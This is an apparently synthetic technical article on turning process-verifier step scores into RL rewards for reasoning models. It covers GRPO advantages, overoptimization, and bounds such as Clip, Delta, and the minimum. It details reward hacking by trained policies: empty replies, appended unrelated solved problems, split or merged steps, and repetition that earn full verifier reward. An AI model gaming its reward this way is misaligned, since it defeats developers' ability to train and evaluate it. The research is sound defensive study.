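# Uncertainty-penalized and conservative use of process verifier scores in policy updates

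## Background: how a step score becomes a policy update

A process verifier, or process reward model (PRM), reads a chain of reasoning and gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers of large language models use these scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, they sample N finished answers to a problem and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores as rewards, and training changes the model so that it writes high-scoring steps more often. A wrong score can spoil one answer in selection, but it does more harm in training, where it changes the model's weights so that the model writes more of whatever the verifier overrated. Conservative use of step scores means limiting this damage, for example by lowering a score in proportion to the verifier's uncertainty, ignoring it where it looks unreliable, or capping the reward for each step.

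### Two meanings of a step score

A fraction's denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem in the interface that human labelers used to grade solutions one step at a time. Suppose a model makes a mistake when it expands a bracket. The scores below are invented for illustration.

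| Step | Chance that this step contains no error | Chance that a continuation from here reaches 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator x; the denominator is 3x − 7. | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 3. So 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 4. So x = 7. | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The columns start to differ at step 3. The expansion is plainly wrong, but a model that later checks its result will find 7/14 = 1/2 and may go back, so some chance of success remains. Step 4 follows correctly from step 3, but leaves almost no chance of success.

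Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call the first kind of label correctness and the second kind value, and they note that a logically correct step does not necessarily raise the chance of a correct answer. Human labels usually record correctness. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 of them and trained their verifier on each solution only up to its first mistake, so they did not have to decide how to grade a valid deduction from a false line. They multiplied the step probabilities into one score per solution and used it for best-of-N selection, not to train a policy (the language model that reinforcement learning updates).

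*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares verifiers trained on different labels. Value labels produced the best verifier for choosing among eight finished answers and the worst for locating errors inside a solution. Human correctness labels produced the reverse. Neither test involved reinforcement learning, but the results suggest that how good a verifier is depends on the task.

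Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) join the two meanings in *Linking Process to Outcome* by training a verifier to predict $h(t)$, the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step $t$, given that it hasn't already. The product of $1-h(t)$ over all steps is then the probability that the final answer is right.

### Monte Carlo labels

Researchers can't directly observe the chance of success from a partial solution, so they estimate it by sampling. They give a language model the problem and the steps so far (the prefix), have it finish the solution N times, and count the number of completions, K, that pass an outcome check, which tests only the final answer. They then train the verifier on K/N, so no human has to read the steps.

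Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built labels this way in *Math-Shepherd*, with N = 8. They describe a soft label, K/N, and a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. They trained on the hard label because it fitted a standard language-modeling pipeline. Under the hard label, even a prefix with a true success chance of 10% receives a 1 about 57% of the time, since $1-0.9^8\approx0.57$.

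With soft labels, the usual loss for a predicted score $p$ is the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\frac{K}{N}\log p+\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\log(1-p)\right].$$

On average, this loss is smallest when $p$ equals the true success chance $q$. But individual labels vary widely around $q$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$. When $q = 0.5$, that is about 0.18 with eight continuations and still 0.125 with sixteen. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that a verifier forced to match $K/N$ may overfit to this sampling noise. They train on the count itself, $K$ successes out of $N$.

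Even with enough samples to remove the scatter, the label would still depend on the model that finishes the solution as well as on the step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong step gets a high label when the continuation repairs it, and a sound step gets a low one when later reasoning fails. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, therefore write the success chance as $q^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy that continues the prefix. When they used a weak model with 2 billion parameters to write 16 continuations per prefix, their verifier's scores were too high, and by a wider margin on unfamiliar problems. They tested the accuracy of scores on a fixed policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, so $q^\pi$ changes even when the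 verifier is fixed.

### From score to gradient

Training adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ along the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token, a word or piece of a word. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes this token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the response or step turned out than some baseline. The update makes the token more likely when $A_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative, and the size of $A_t$ sets how far the weights move. The verifier's scores enter the gradient only through $A_t$, so handling them cautiously affects the gradient only by changing $A_t$.

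*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the recipe now common for reasoning models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G responses to the same problem, gives each a reward $r_i$, and sets

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If the reward is a single number for the whole response, every token in it gets the same advantage. The full objective also clips large changes in a token's probability and penalizes drift away from a reference model.

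The leave-one-out alternative compares each response with the mean of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

Because the other responses are independent draws, subtracting their mean reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that leaving out the response's own reward gives the same result as subtracting the full group mean and multiplying the difference by G/(G − 1). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, accordingly predicts only a modest difference in practice.

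Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If four responses have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the first an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58, while leave-one-out gives 1 and about −0.33. If a learned verifier instead scores the four responses 0.84, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the GRPO advantages stay the same, but the leave-one-out advantages shrink to 0.04 and about −0.013. A gap of 0.04 between two learned scores may be entirely verifier error, yet GRPO gives it the same weight in the update as a gap of 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops both the division and a term that depends on response length.

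Even a fallible verifier can add information to an outcome check. If all responses in a group get the same outcome reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model began training with no correct response on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Step scores can still differ between those failed responses. There is some evidence that step rewards help. Wang and colleagues used PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that learns its baseline, to train the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step rewards and to 31.3% with a reward model that scored whole answers. Liu and colleagues, reviewing later work, find the advantage of step-level verifiers less clear in reinforcement learning than in selection.

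### Summing step scores into returns

A step affects everything the policy writes after it, so most recipes credit it with later rewards as well as its own. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) contrast an outcome reward, which arrives once at the end, with step rewards, which arrive at every step boundary and whose expected sum the policy is trained to maximize. The return of step $j$ is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, $c_j=\sum_{k\ge j}r_k$.

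With the right-hand scores in the table, the returns of the four steps are 2.15, 1.25, 0.30 and 0.05. Suppose the verifier overlooks the faulty expansion in step 3 and scores the step 0.95 instead of the correct 0.25. The returns become 2.85, 1.95, 1.00 and 0.05, so one wrong score raises the returns of the first three steps by 0.70 each. Steps 1 and 2 are sound, so the undeserved credit is perhaps harmless for them in this case, but they receive it for leading up to a mistake.

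Methods differ in whether they normalize step scores before or after summing them. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* first normalizes each step score by the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group and then sums from each step onward, so a below-average step lowers the advantages of the steps before it. Agrawal and colleagues sum first and then normalize the returns. Since raw scores are rarely negative, early steps then tend to have larger returns than late ones, and a shared baseline gives them higher advantages for that reason alone.

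Summing value scores also counts the same future outcome more than once, because each score already estimates the chance that the finished solution will be right. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by rewarding each step with $\log(1-h(t))$. Over a whole solution, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the predicted chance of a right answer, and each step receives only the change it caused.

### Overoptimization

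The true reward is what the developer wants from the policy, such as right answers reached by sound reasoning, and the proxy reward is what the verifier gives. Overoptimization is the stage of training where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a narrower definition that covers only the case where the true reward falls. The broader definition is more useful for step scores, because a policy whose score rises while its accuracy stays flat is already learning the wrong thing.

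The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who worked with reward models for whole answers. Human judgments were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model supplied the true reward, and smaller models trained on its verdicts served as proxies. The researchers tracked $d$, the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point). Under reinforcement learning the gold reward followed

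$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Beyond that distance, further training against the proxy makes the policy worse. The formula came out of curve fitting on one family of models, and nothing guarantees the same shape for step scores.

### Noisy and misdirected gradients

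Let $e$ be the error in a score, meaning the verifier's score minus the correct score. Ignoring normalization, the error adds $\mathbb{E}[e\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$ to the gradient. If $e$ is random and unrelated to what the policy wrote, this term is zero, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples. A leave-one-out baseline adds no bias for the same reason. The error still makes individual updates noisy, but the accumulated noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, while the useful signal grows in proportion to that number.

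When an error favors a particular kind of step, however, the extra term points toward that kind of step at every update. It therefore accumulates as fast as the signal does, and a larger batch only estimates the wrong direction more precisely. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives an upper bound on this bias that is proportional to the verifier's error rate, and notes that the bias can scale with the full bound when the gradients on the wrongly scored steps point in the same direction.

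Outcome checks that err at random fall in between, because their errors depend on whether the answer was right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, if a check passes wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, the average signal is multiplied by $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With both rates at 20%, the policy still learns in the right direction, but the signal is 60% as strong. (The factor is exact when the advantage only subtracts the mean; dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.) In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a mathematics test after the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30% flips, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

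Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for continuous rewards. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would always rise with the proxy, but more slowly. They saw the true reward fall, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation.

Experiments that control the kind of error support the same conclusion. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted outcome checks. Moderate random errors delayed learning. False passes that depended on a feature of the response led to plateaus or collapse, in one case even though false passes were very rare at the start.

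*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to step scores. The policy explained access-control decisions, and a program could compute exactly which reasons mattered, so the true reward was known for every sample. Random verifier errors weakened learning. With a verifier that could not detect superfluous reasons, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Before training, that verifier had ranked 20.8% of explanation pairs wrongly, compared with 30.8% for the noisiest random verifier in the same audit. The task is narrow and the models are small, but the result is evidence against judging a verifier by its error rate alone.

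A learned process verifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, including when the score is wrong. Training partly averages out the noise in its Monte Carlo labels, but the remaining error becomes a fixed function of the text, and sampling more responses cannot remove it. Some of these fixed errors are specific to single problems and push in unrelated directions, so over a large training set they may act much like noise. Others are tied to a writing habit that the policy can learn and repeat on every problem. A score of 0.95 is not enough to determine whether the step deserves it or, if not, which kind of error produced it.

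## How policies exploit step scores, and simple bounds that limit it

A step can earn an undeserved score because of its content, for example by using impressive notation or by asserting nothing. A policy can also exploit the arithmetic that turns step scores into a return, raising its return by writing more or fewer steps. Capping the scores, taking differences between them or using their minimum changes that arithmetic without estimating the verifier's uncertainty. These methods stop several forms of padding, but an empty response can still earn the highest reward.

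Training also proceeds in steps, so "update" below means one round of training and "step" always means a step of reasoning.

### Training on the verifier alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used GRPO to train the small general-purpose language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition. They took the whole reward from a process verifier and logged final-answer accuracy without training on it. They ran the experiment once with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the verifier and once with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork verifier estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they rewarded each response with the score of its last step. The Qwen verifier is meant to find the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

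With the Skywork verifier, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems in the set. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning.

To measure how much of the higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 examination, which it had not trained on, without changing the mathematics. If the higher reward came from better mathematics, rewording should not lower it.

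| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. This is a large drop for such an edit, since rewording ordinary solutions lowered a bigger Skywork verifier's scores by only 0.02 on average. However, the comparison has no reworded solutions from the untrained policy, so part of the 0.169 may be a drop that rewording any solution would cause with this verifier. The other 57% did not come from better reasoning either, since accuracy barely changed. Rewording changes the phrasing but keeps the steps, including any that only look like progress. The share of the gain that did not come from better reasoning is therefore probably well above 43%.

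AIME problems are far too hard for a model of this size, so the policy had little chance of earning reward by solving them. When the problems are within the model's reach, training can improve accuracy at first. In *PAPO* (2026), a process reward that graded reasoning against a rubric raised accuracy to 44.0% over the first 300 updates. Responses then grew much longer because wordy answers scored higher, and accuracy stalled. After update 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates, while the reward reached its maximum of 1.0.

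The run with the Qwen verifier failed faster. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy dropped to zero, because the policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the lowest step score in the response, so this single step, which contains no error, earned the full reward.

An invented example shows how GRPO reinforces such a sentence. Suppose one of eight responses to a problem is the empty sentence, with a reward of 1.0, and the other seven are real attempts that each contain a mistake and get 0.1. The empty sentence has an advantage of about 2.65 and each attempt about −0.38. After enough updates of this kind, all eight responses are the empty sentence. Their rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer move the policy back toward solving problems.

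The Qwen verifier would have looked better in tests run before training. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question but left the solution as it was, the Qwen verifier's score fell by 0.85 on average and the larger Skywork verifier's by 0.45. When they added an unfounded assumption to the reasoning, the Qwen verifier's score fell by 0.78 and the Skywork verifier's by 0.15. But deleting the question altogether lowered the Qwen verifier's score by only 0.07, a weakness that may have helped a sentence that fits any question score well. Even without that weakness, being good at finding errors would not protect a verifier against a response that contains none.

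A similar collapse can happen without a process verifier. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes models trained to answer questions from retrieved documents, with a reward for sentences that the documents support. Under GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B ended up producing sentences such as "A film was made." It received a reward of 99.8 but an exact-match score of only 0.5.

### Appending, splitting and merging steps

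Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a different kind of process verifier, a language model that writes a verdict on each step, then a final yes or no on the whole solution. They tried several ways of turning these verdicts into a reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and the policy learned a different exploit for each.

When the final verdict was the whole reward, the policy learned to attempt the actual problem and then append an unrelated problem with a correct solution. The verifier judged the appended problem and approved the response. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. A format rule stopped this by giving no reward unless the response had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. Under that rule, training with the best verifier, which had been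 useless as a reward without it, produced a policy that averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on an outcome check.

Inflated step counts appeared when the reward included the share of correct steps. If the verifier approves $k$ of $n$ steps and gives the final verdict $y$ (1 or 0), this reward is

$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y.$$

The policy began to split simple operations into several steps. At update 80 it solved one problem in 19 steps; by update 270 it took 39 steps on the same problem, spreading plain additions over several lines. If each version has one bad step, splitting raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only about 0.011 to the reward. But when every response in a group gets the same final verdict, the rewards differ only by small amounts like this, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales them up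 to advantages of ordinary size. Of the four reward designs that Rahman and colleagues compared, this one produced the lowest accuracy.

A third design led the policy to wrap whole solutions in one step marker. It gives each step $+1$ or $-1$ divided by the number of steps in the solution, normalizes these values over all steps in the group, and sums them from each step onward. Suppose a group holds two fully correct solutions, one written as a single step and one as ten. The single step gets 1 and each of the ten gets 0.1, so both solutions total 1. But the mean over all eleven steps is about 0.18, so the single step is above the mean and each of the ten is below it. After normalization and summing, the single step has an advantage of about $+3.16$ and the first of the ten steps has about $-3.16$.

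Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) encountered the same bias in *Stop Summation*. They first subtracted an average step reward at every step, which penalized long solutions more than short ones, and their policy stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps. They removed the bias by computing the baseline per token over a fixed maximum length, so merging steps no longer changed the baseline.

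Limits on length or step count would not catch every kind of padding. In the access-control experiment of Arunkumar and colleagues, the policy learned to cite about eight features of a request when only three determined the decision, yet its word count stayed normal. A second flawed verifier, which rewarded relevant reasons and ignored irrelevant ones, produced the same behavior. The score from that verifier ended at 0.974, while the true reward ended at 0.692.

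### Clip and Delta

Two of the earliest bounds on step rewards come from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on the sum of step scores plus an outcome check with five times the weight of a step score. The policy still learned to write very many short steps. Its solution to one sequence problem opened with "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and later included steps of a single word or an emoji. The verifier gave those later steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score added to the sum, and the response's return was 146.42.

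Two familiar remedies for long responses, dividing the return by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed penalty per step, did not remove the incentive for repetition. When parts of a correct solution were repeated, some of the repetitive versions still had a higher return than the original under each remedy.

Their first bound, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero:

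$$\text{reward}_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0).$$

A step now gets a negative reward if it scores below $\eta$ and zero reward otherwise, so adding steps can never raise the return. If filler steps score below $\eta$, each one lowers it.

The second bound, Delta, replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one. In a solution with $K$ steps, the rewards are

$$d_k=\begin{cases}r_k-r_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K.\end{cases}$$

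The last step gets no process reward because the outcome check already covers it. For any step before the last, the return is then

$$(r_k-r_{k+1})+(r_{k+1}-r_{k+2})+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_k.$$

Every later score appears in this telescoping sum once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they all cancel. A hundred filler steps with a score of 0.95 would add 95 to the return of every earlier step under the plain sum, but nothing under Delta.

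Cancellation also limits the damage from a single wrong score. In the fraction problem at the start, the third step's inflated score also raised the returns of the two steps before it. With Delta, the four returns become 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 0, so the wrong score raises only the faulty step's return.

The policy still has some incentive to pad. A filler step's score counts in that step's update, while the final step gets no process reward, so the policy can gain a little by delaying it. This gain is at most one step score at each point where the policy could stop, and it no longer grows with the number of steps that follow.

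These are the results on the MATH test set. The greedy column is accuracy when the policy always picks its most likely next token, and the sampled column is accuracy when it draws tokens at random from its predicted probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome check only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome check + raw step scores (after 1 epoch) | 11.16 | 14.68 |
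| Outcome check + normalized step scores (after 5 epochs) | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Outcome check + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome check + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Outcome check + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Raw step scores made the policy worse than before training. Clip and Delta prevented this, but together they beat the outcome check alone by only about one percentage point. The benefit was similarly modest on five other models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one of them ended with slightly lower greedy accuracy than with the outcome check alone. Every run included an outcome check, so neither bound was tested without one.

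*SHAPE* (2026) also rewards differences but subtracts in the opposite order. It credits a segment of reasoning with the rise in the estimated chance of success, and it discounts that chance more heavily when the segment is long. This follows potential-based reward shaping, an older technique. A filler step that leaves the chance of success unchanged then gets zero reward, or slightly less after the discount, whereas Delta would still give it its own score as a reward. *SHAPE* takes its estimates from explicit rules rather than from a learned verifier, which it treats as too easy to exploit.

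### Taking the minimum

When developers use a process verifier for best-of-N selection, they often judge a solution by its lowest step score, because one wrong step is enough to spoil it. Cheng and colleagues argue that training should do the same. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum of future rewards with their minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a response of $n$ steps, the return of step $t$ is

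$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

Under the minimum, the worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score as their return, and later steps get 0. Suppose a correctness verifier scores the steps of the fraction solution 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.97. The plain sum gives returns of 2.96, 1.97, 0.99 and 0.97, so the first step gets the highest return even though the solution fails. The minimum gives 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.

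In practice PURE approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores before the usual sum:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

With a small temperature $T$ (0.1 in the paper), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The rest of the training code stays the same.

The sum of step scores grows with the number of steps, but the minimum stays within the range of a single score, so high-scoring filler cannot raise it. Steps that only plan tend to score well, while steps that do calculations risk a mistake. When trained on the sum, the policy of Cheng and colleagues learned to plan without solving. Asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, it described seven stages of a solution and never computed a number.

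However, the minimum does not protect against a verifier that overrates the worst step. If the verifier scores the faulty third step 0.95, the returns of the first three steps rise from 0.02 to 0.95, and the whole solution looks sound.

Cheng and colleagues trained their verifier on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and used about 8,000 MATH problems for reinforcement learning. The table shows average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

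| Policy | Untrained | Outcome check on all problems | Step scores only | Step scores + outcome check on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only, the published average is 49.3, but the five published scores average 48.3.)

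Step scores alone did about as well as outcome checks and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark with roughly 30% as many updates. The best result, 53.3, is less solid than it looks because nearly all of its lead over step scores alone comes from nine more correct answers on AMC 2023, a 40-problem test. The table also lists the best checkpoint from each run, so it does not show what happened to the policy later.

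With the plain sum, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, with or without outcome checks. With the minimum and step scores alone, it lasted until update 270, when answer accuracy dropped sharply while the verifier's reward kept rising. Every run on step scores alone eventually failed this way. Adding outcome checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main experiment.

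Outcome checks can also reward bad responses. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and kept the outcome check on a tenth of the problems. Up to update 360, only wrong responses were long and repetitive. At update 361, some highly repetitive responses reached the right answer and earned the outcome reward. The process verifier did not penalize them either, because its training data contained no such repetition. By update 365, about 2,500 responses later at 512 per update, the run had collapsed. The researchers then gave zero outcome reward to responses that a text-matching program flagged as repetitive, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

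Taking the minimum could not have prevented this, because a repeated true step is still true and a verifier of correctness should not give it a low score.

How long the minimum prevents exploitation also depends on the verifier. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) reran PURE's code with two verifiers of their own. Both started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and trained on the same solutions, one with human step labels and the other with no labels. They were about equally good at choosing among eight finished answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%. But when the labeled verifier was used for reinforcement learning, training collapsed in under 50 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the unlabeled verifier, both policies finished training without signs of exploitation.

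The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was harder to protect. At least one run with each verifier ended in exploitation, even with outcome checks on 10% of the problems. This remedy, which worked for Cheng and colleagues, is therefore not reliable. Gadetsky and colleagues investigated why the unlabeled verifier was more resistant to exploitation but have no full explanation.

### The empty sentence under each bound

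When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, their runs ended much like the Qwen run in *Reward Under Attack*. The policy answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to how the verifier scores steps. It uses only the question and the text so far, so the score for an opening sentence can't reflect whether a solution follows.

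The sentence about solving the problem step by step contains no error, so a perfect verifier of correctness would give it the same high score with full confidence. Lowering the reward in proportion to the verifier's uncertainty would therefore change little. A verifier that estimates the chance of success is less vulnerable, because an empty sentence should leave that chance unchanged. On AIME problems, the small policy's chance of success was close to zero, which may be why the Skywork run ended in elaborate solutions instead of empty ones.

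The next table compares an honest solution with empty replies, using invented scores from a verifier of correctness. The honest solution is correct, but verifier uncertainty lowers the score of its difficult second step, so its four steps score 0.95, 0.70, 0.97 and 0.92. Each empty sentence scores 1.00. The table shows the total process reward for each response, without any outcome check.

| Rule | Honest solution | One empty sentence | Two empty sentences |
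|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.54 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Clip, with η = 0.9 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the plain sum ranks the honest solution first, and it does so because that solution is longer, which is the same property that padding exploits. Clip and the minimum both give an empty reply their highest possible reward. The Qwen run is direct evidence of what happens with the minimum, since Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. Delta gives a single empty sentence no reward, but only because it ignores the last step, so the policy can get around this by adding a second empty sentence.

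Clip and the minimum not only fail to penalize empty replies but also push the policy toward them, because under both rules an additional step can lower the total but never raise it. If each step in a real attempt has a 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution avoids all low scores only about 60% of the time, while a single safe sentence avoids them at least 95% of the time. This pressure to write less is stronger on harder problems.

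Developers can also limit how long the step scores count. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit video with software tools, using a judge that scored each turn. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reversed this. On three kinds of task, the policy then scored about as well as with outcome rewards alone (0.568 versus 0.559), and on a fourth it improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050. However, the schedule was based on a run that had already failed, and the right time to remove the process reward will differ between verifiers. If the weight reaches zero only after the policy has settled on an empty sentence, every response gets the same failing outcome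 reward, so GRPO has no signal to learn from.

The format rule in *ScalePRM* gives zero to any response without a boxed result. Its purpose was to stop appended problems, but it also catches the empty sentence. To earn a reward, the policy must include an answer, which gives the verifier a claim that can be wrong. A bare guess in a box would satisfy the rule, so the verifier still has to detect unsupported answers.

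An outcome check rejects both the empty sentence and the wrong guess, and it probably provided much of the protection in the Clip and Delta experiments. Adding its result to the step scores helps only on problems the policy sometimes solves. If the policy never solves a problem, real attempts and empty replies all fail the check, so the step scores determine the update, and under Clip or the minimum they favor the empty reply. Multiplying the step scores by the result of the check, which prevented the collapse in *PAPO*, removes that advantage because both responses receive zero.

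## Calibration: what a step score says about the chance of success

Calibration corrects the step scores themselves, whereas Clip, Delta and the minimum change only how the scores combine. If a verifier that estimates the chance of success is calibrated, 80% of continuations from the steps it scores 0.8 succeed. Calibrating a verifier that is too optimistic about every step would lower the rewards it gives. It is unclear whether calibration protects a policy in training, because nearly all the evidence comes from fixed policies.

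### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure calibration by sampling continuations from many prefixes and comparing the observed success rates with the verifier's scores. Here are four invented prefixes.

| Prefix | Score | Success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

The Brier score is the mean squared error, here (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04)/4 = 0.055. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) also uses a positive Brier score, which sets negative errors (underestimates) to zero before squaring. Here it is 0.05, so overestimates account for nearly all of the error. Overestimates are also more dangerous in training, because updates reinforce overrated steps.

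Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by score and compares the mean score $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the mean success rate $\bar q_b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b-\bar q_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. The two prefixes with a score of 0.9 have a mean success rate of 0.75, a gap of 0.15. The other two have a gap of 0.05, so the ECE is 0.10. Within the first bin, the underestimate for A cancels part of the overestimate for B.

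Because of this cancellation, a verifier that gave all four prefixes their average success rate, 0.55, would have an ECE of zero, even though its scores could not separate good steps from bad ones. Its Brier score would be 0.083, worse than before. Sampling noise inflates the Brier score when the success rate is only an estimate. With eight continuations per prefix, it raises the expected score by up to 0.031, even for a perfect verifier.

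Both measures are averages over a set of predictions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that calibration doesn't measure the accuracy of any single prediction. Suppose a verifier scores 1,000 steps 0.9. If 990 of them have a success rate of 0.909 and the other ten always fail, the average success rate is 0.90 and the calibration is perfect. A policy that learns to write only steps like those ten still receives 0.9 for each one.

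### Two parts of the error

Because a step's chance of success depends on the policy that continues from it, Qiao and colleagues split the error of a score into two parts. Let $r(c)$ be the score of a prefix $c$, $\pi_1$ the policy that wrote the continuations for the verifier's training labels, and $\pi_2$ the policy that the verifier now scores. Then

$$r(c)-q^{\pi_2}(c)=\underbrace{r(c)-q^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{verifier's error}}+\underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(c)-q^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{change of policy}}.$$

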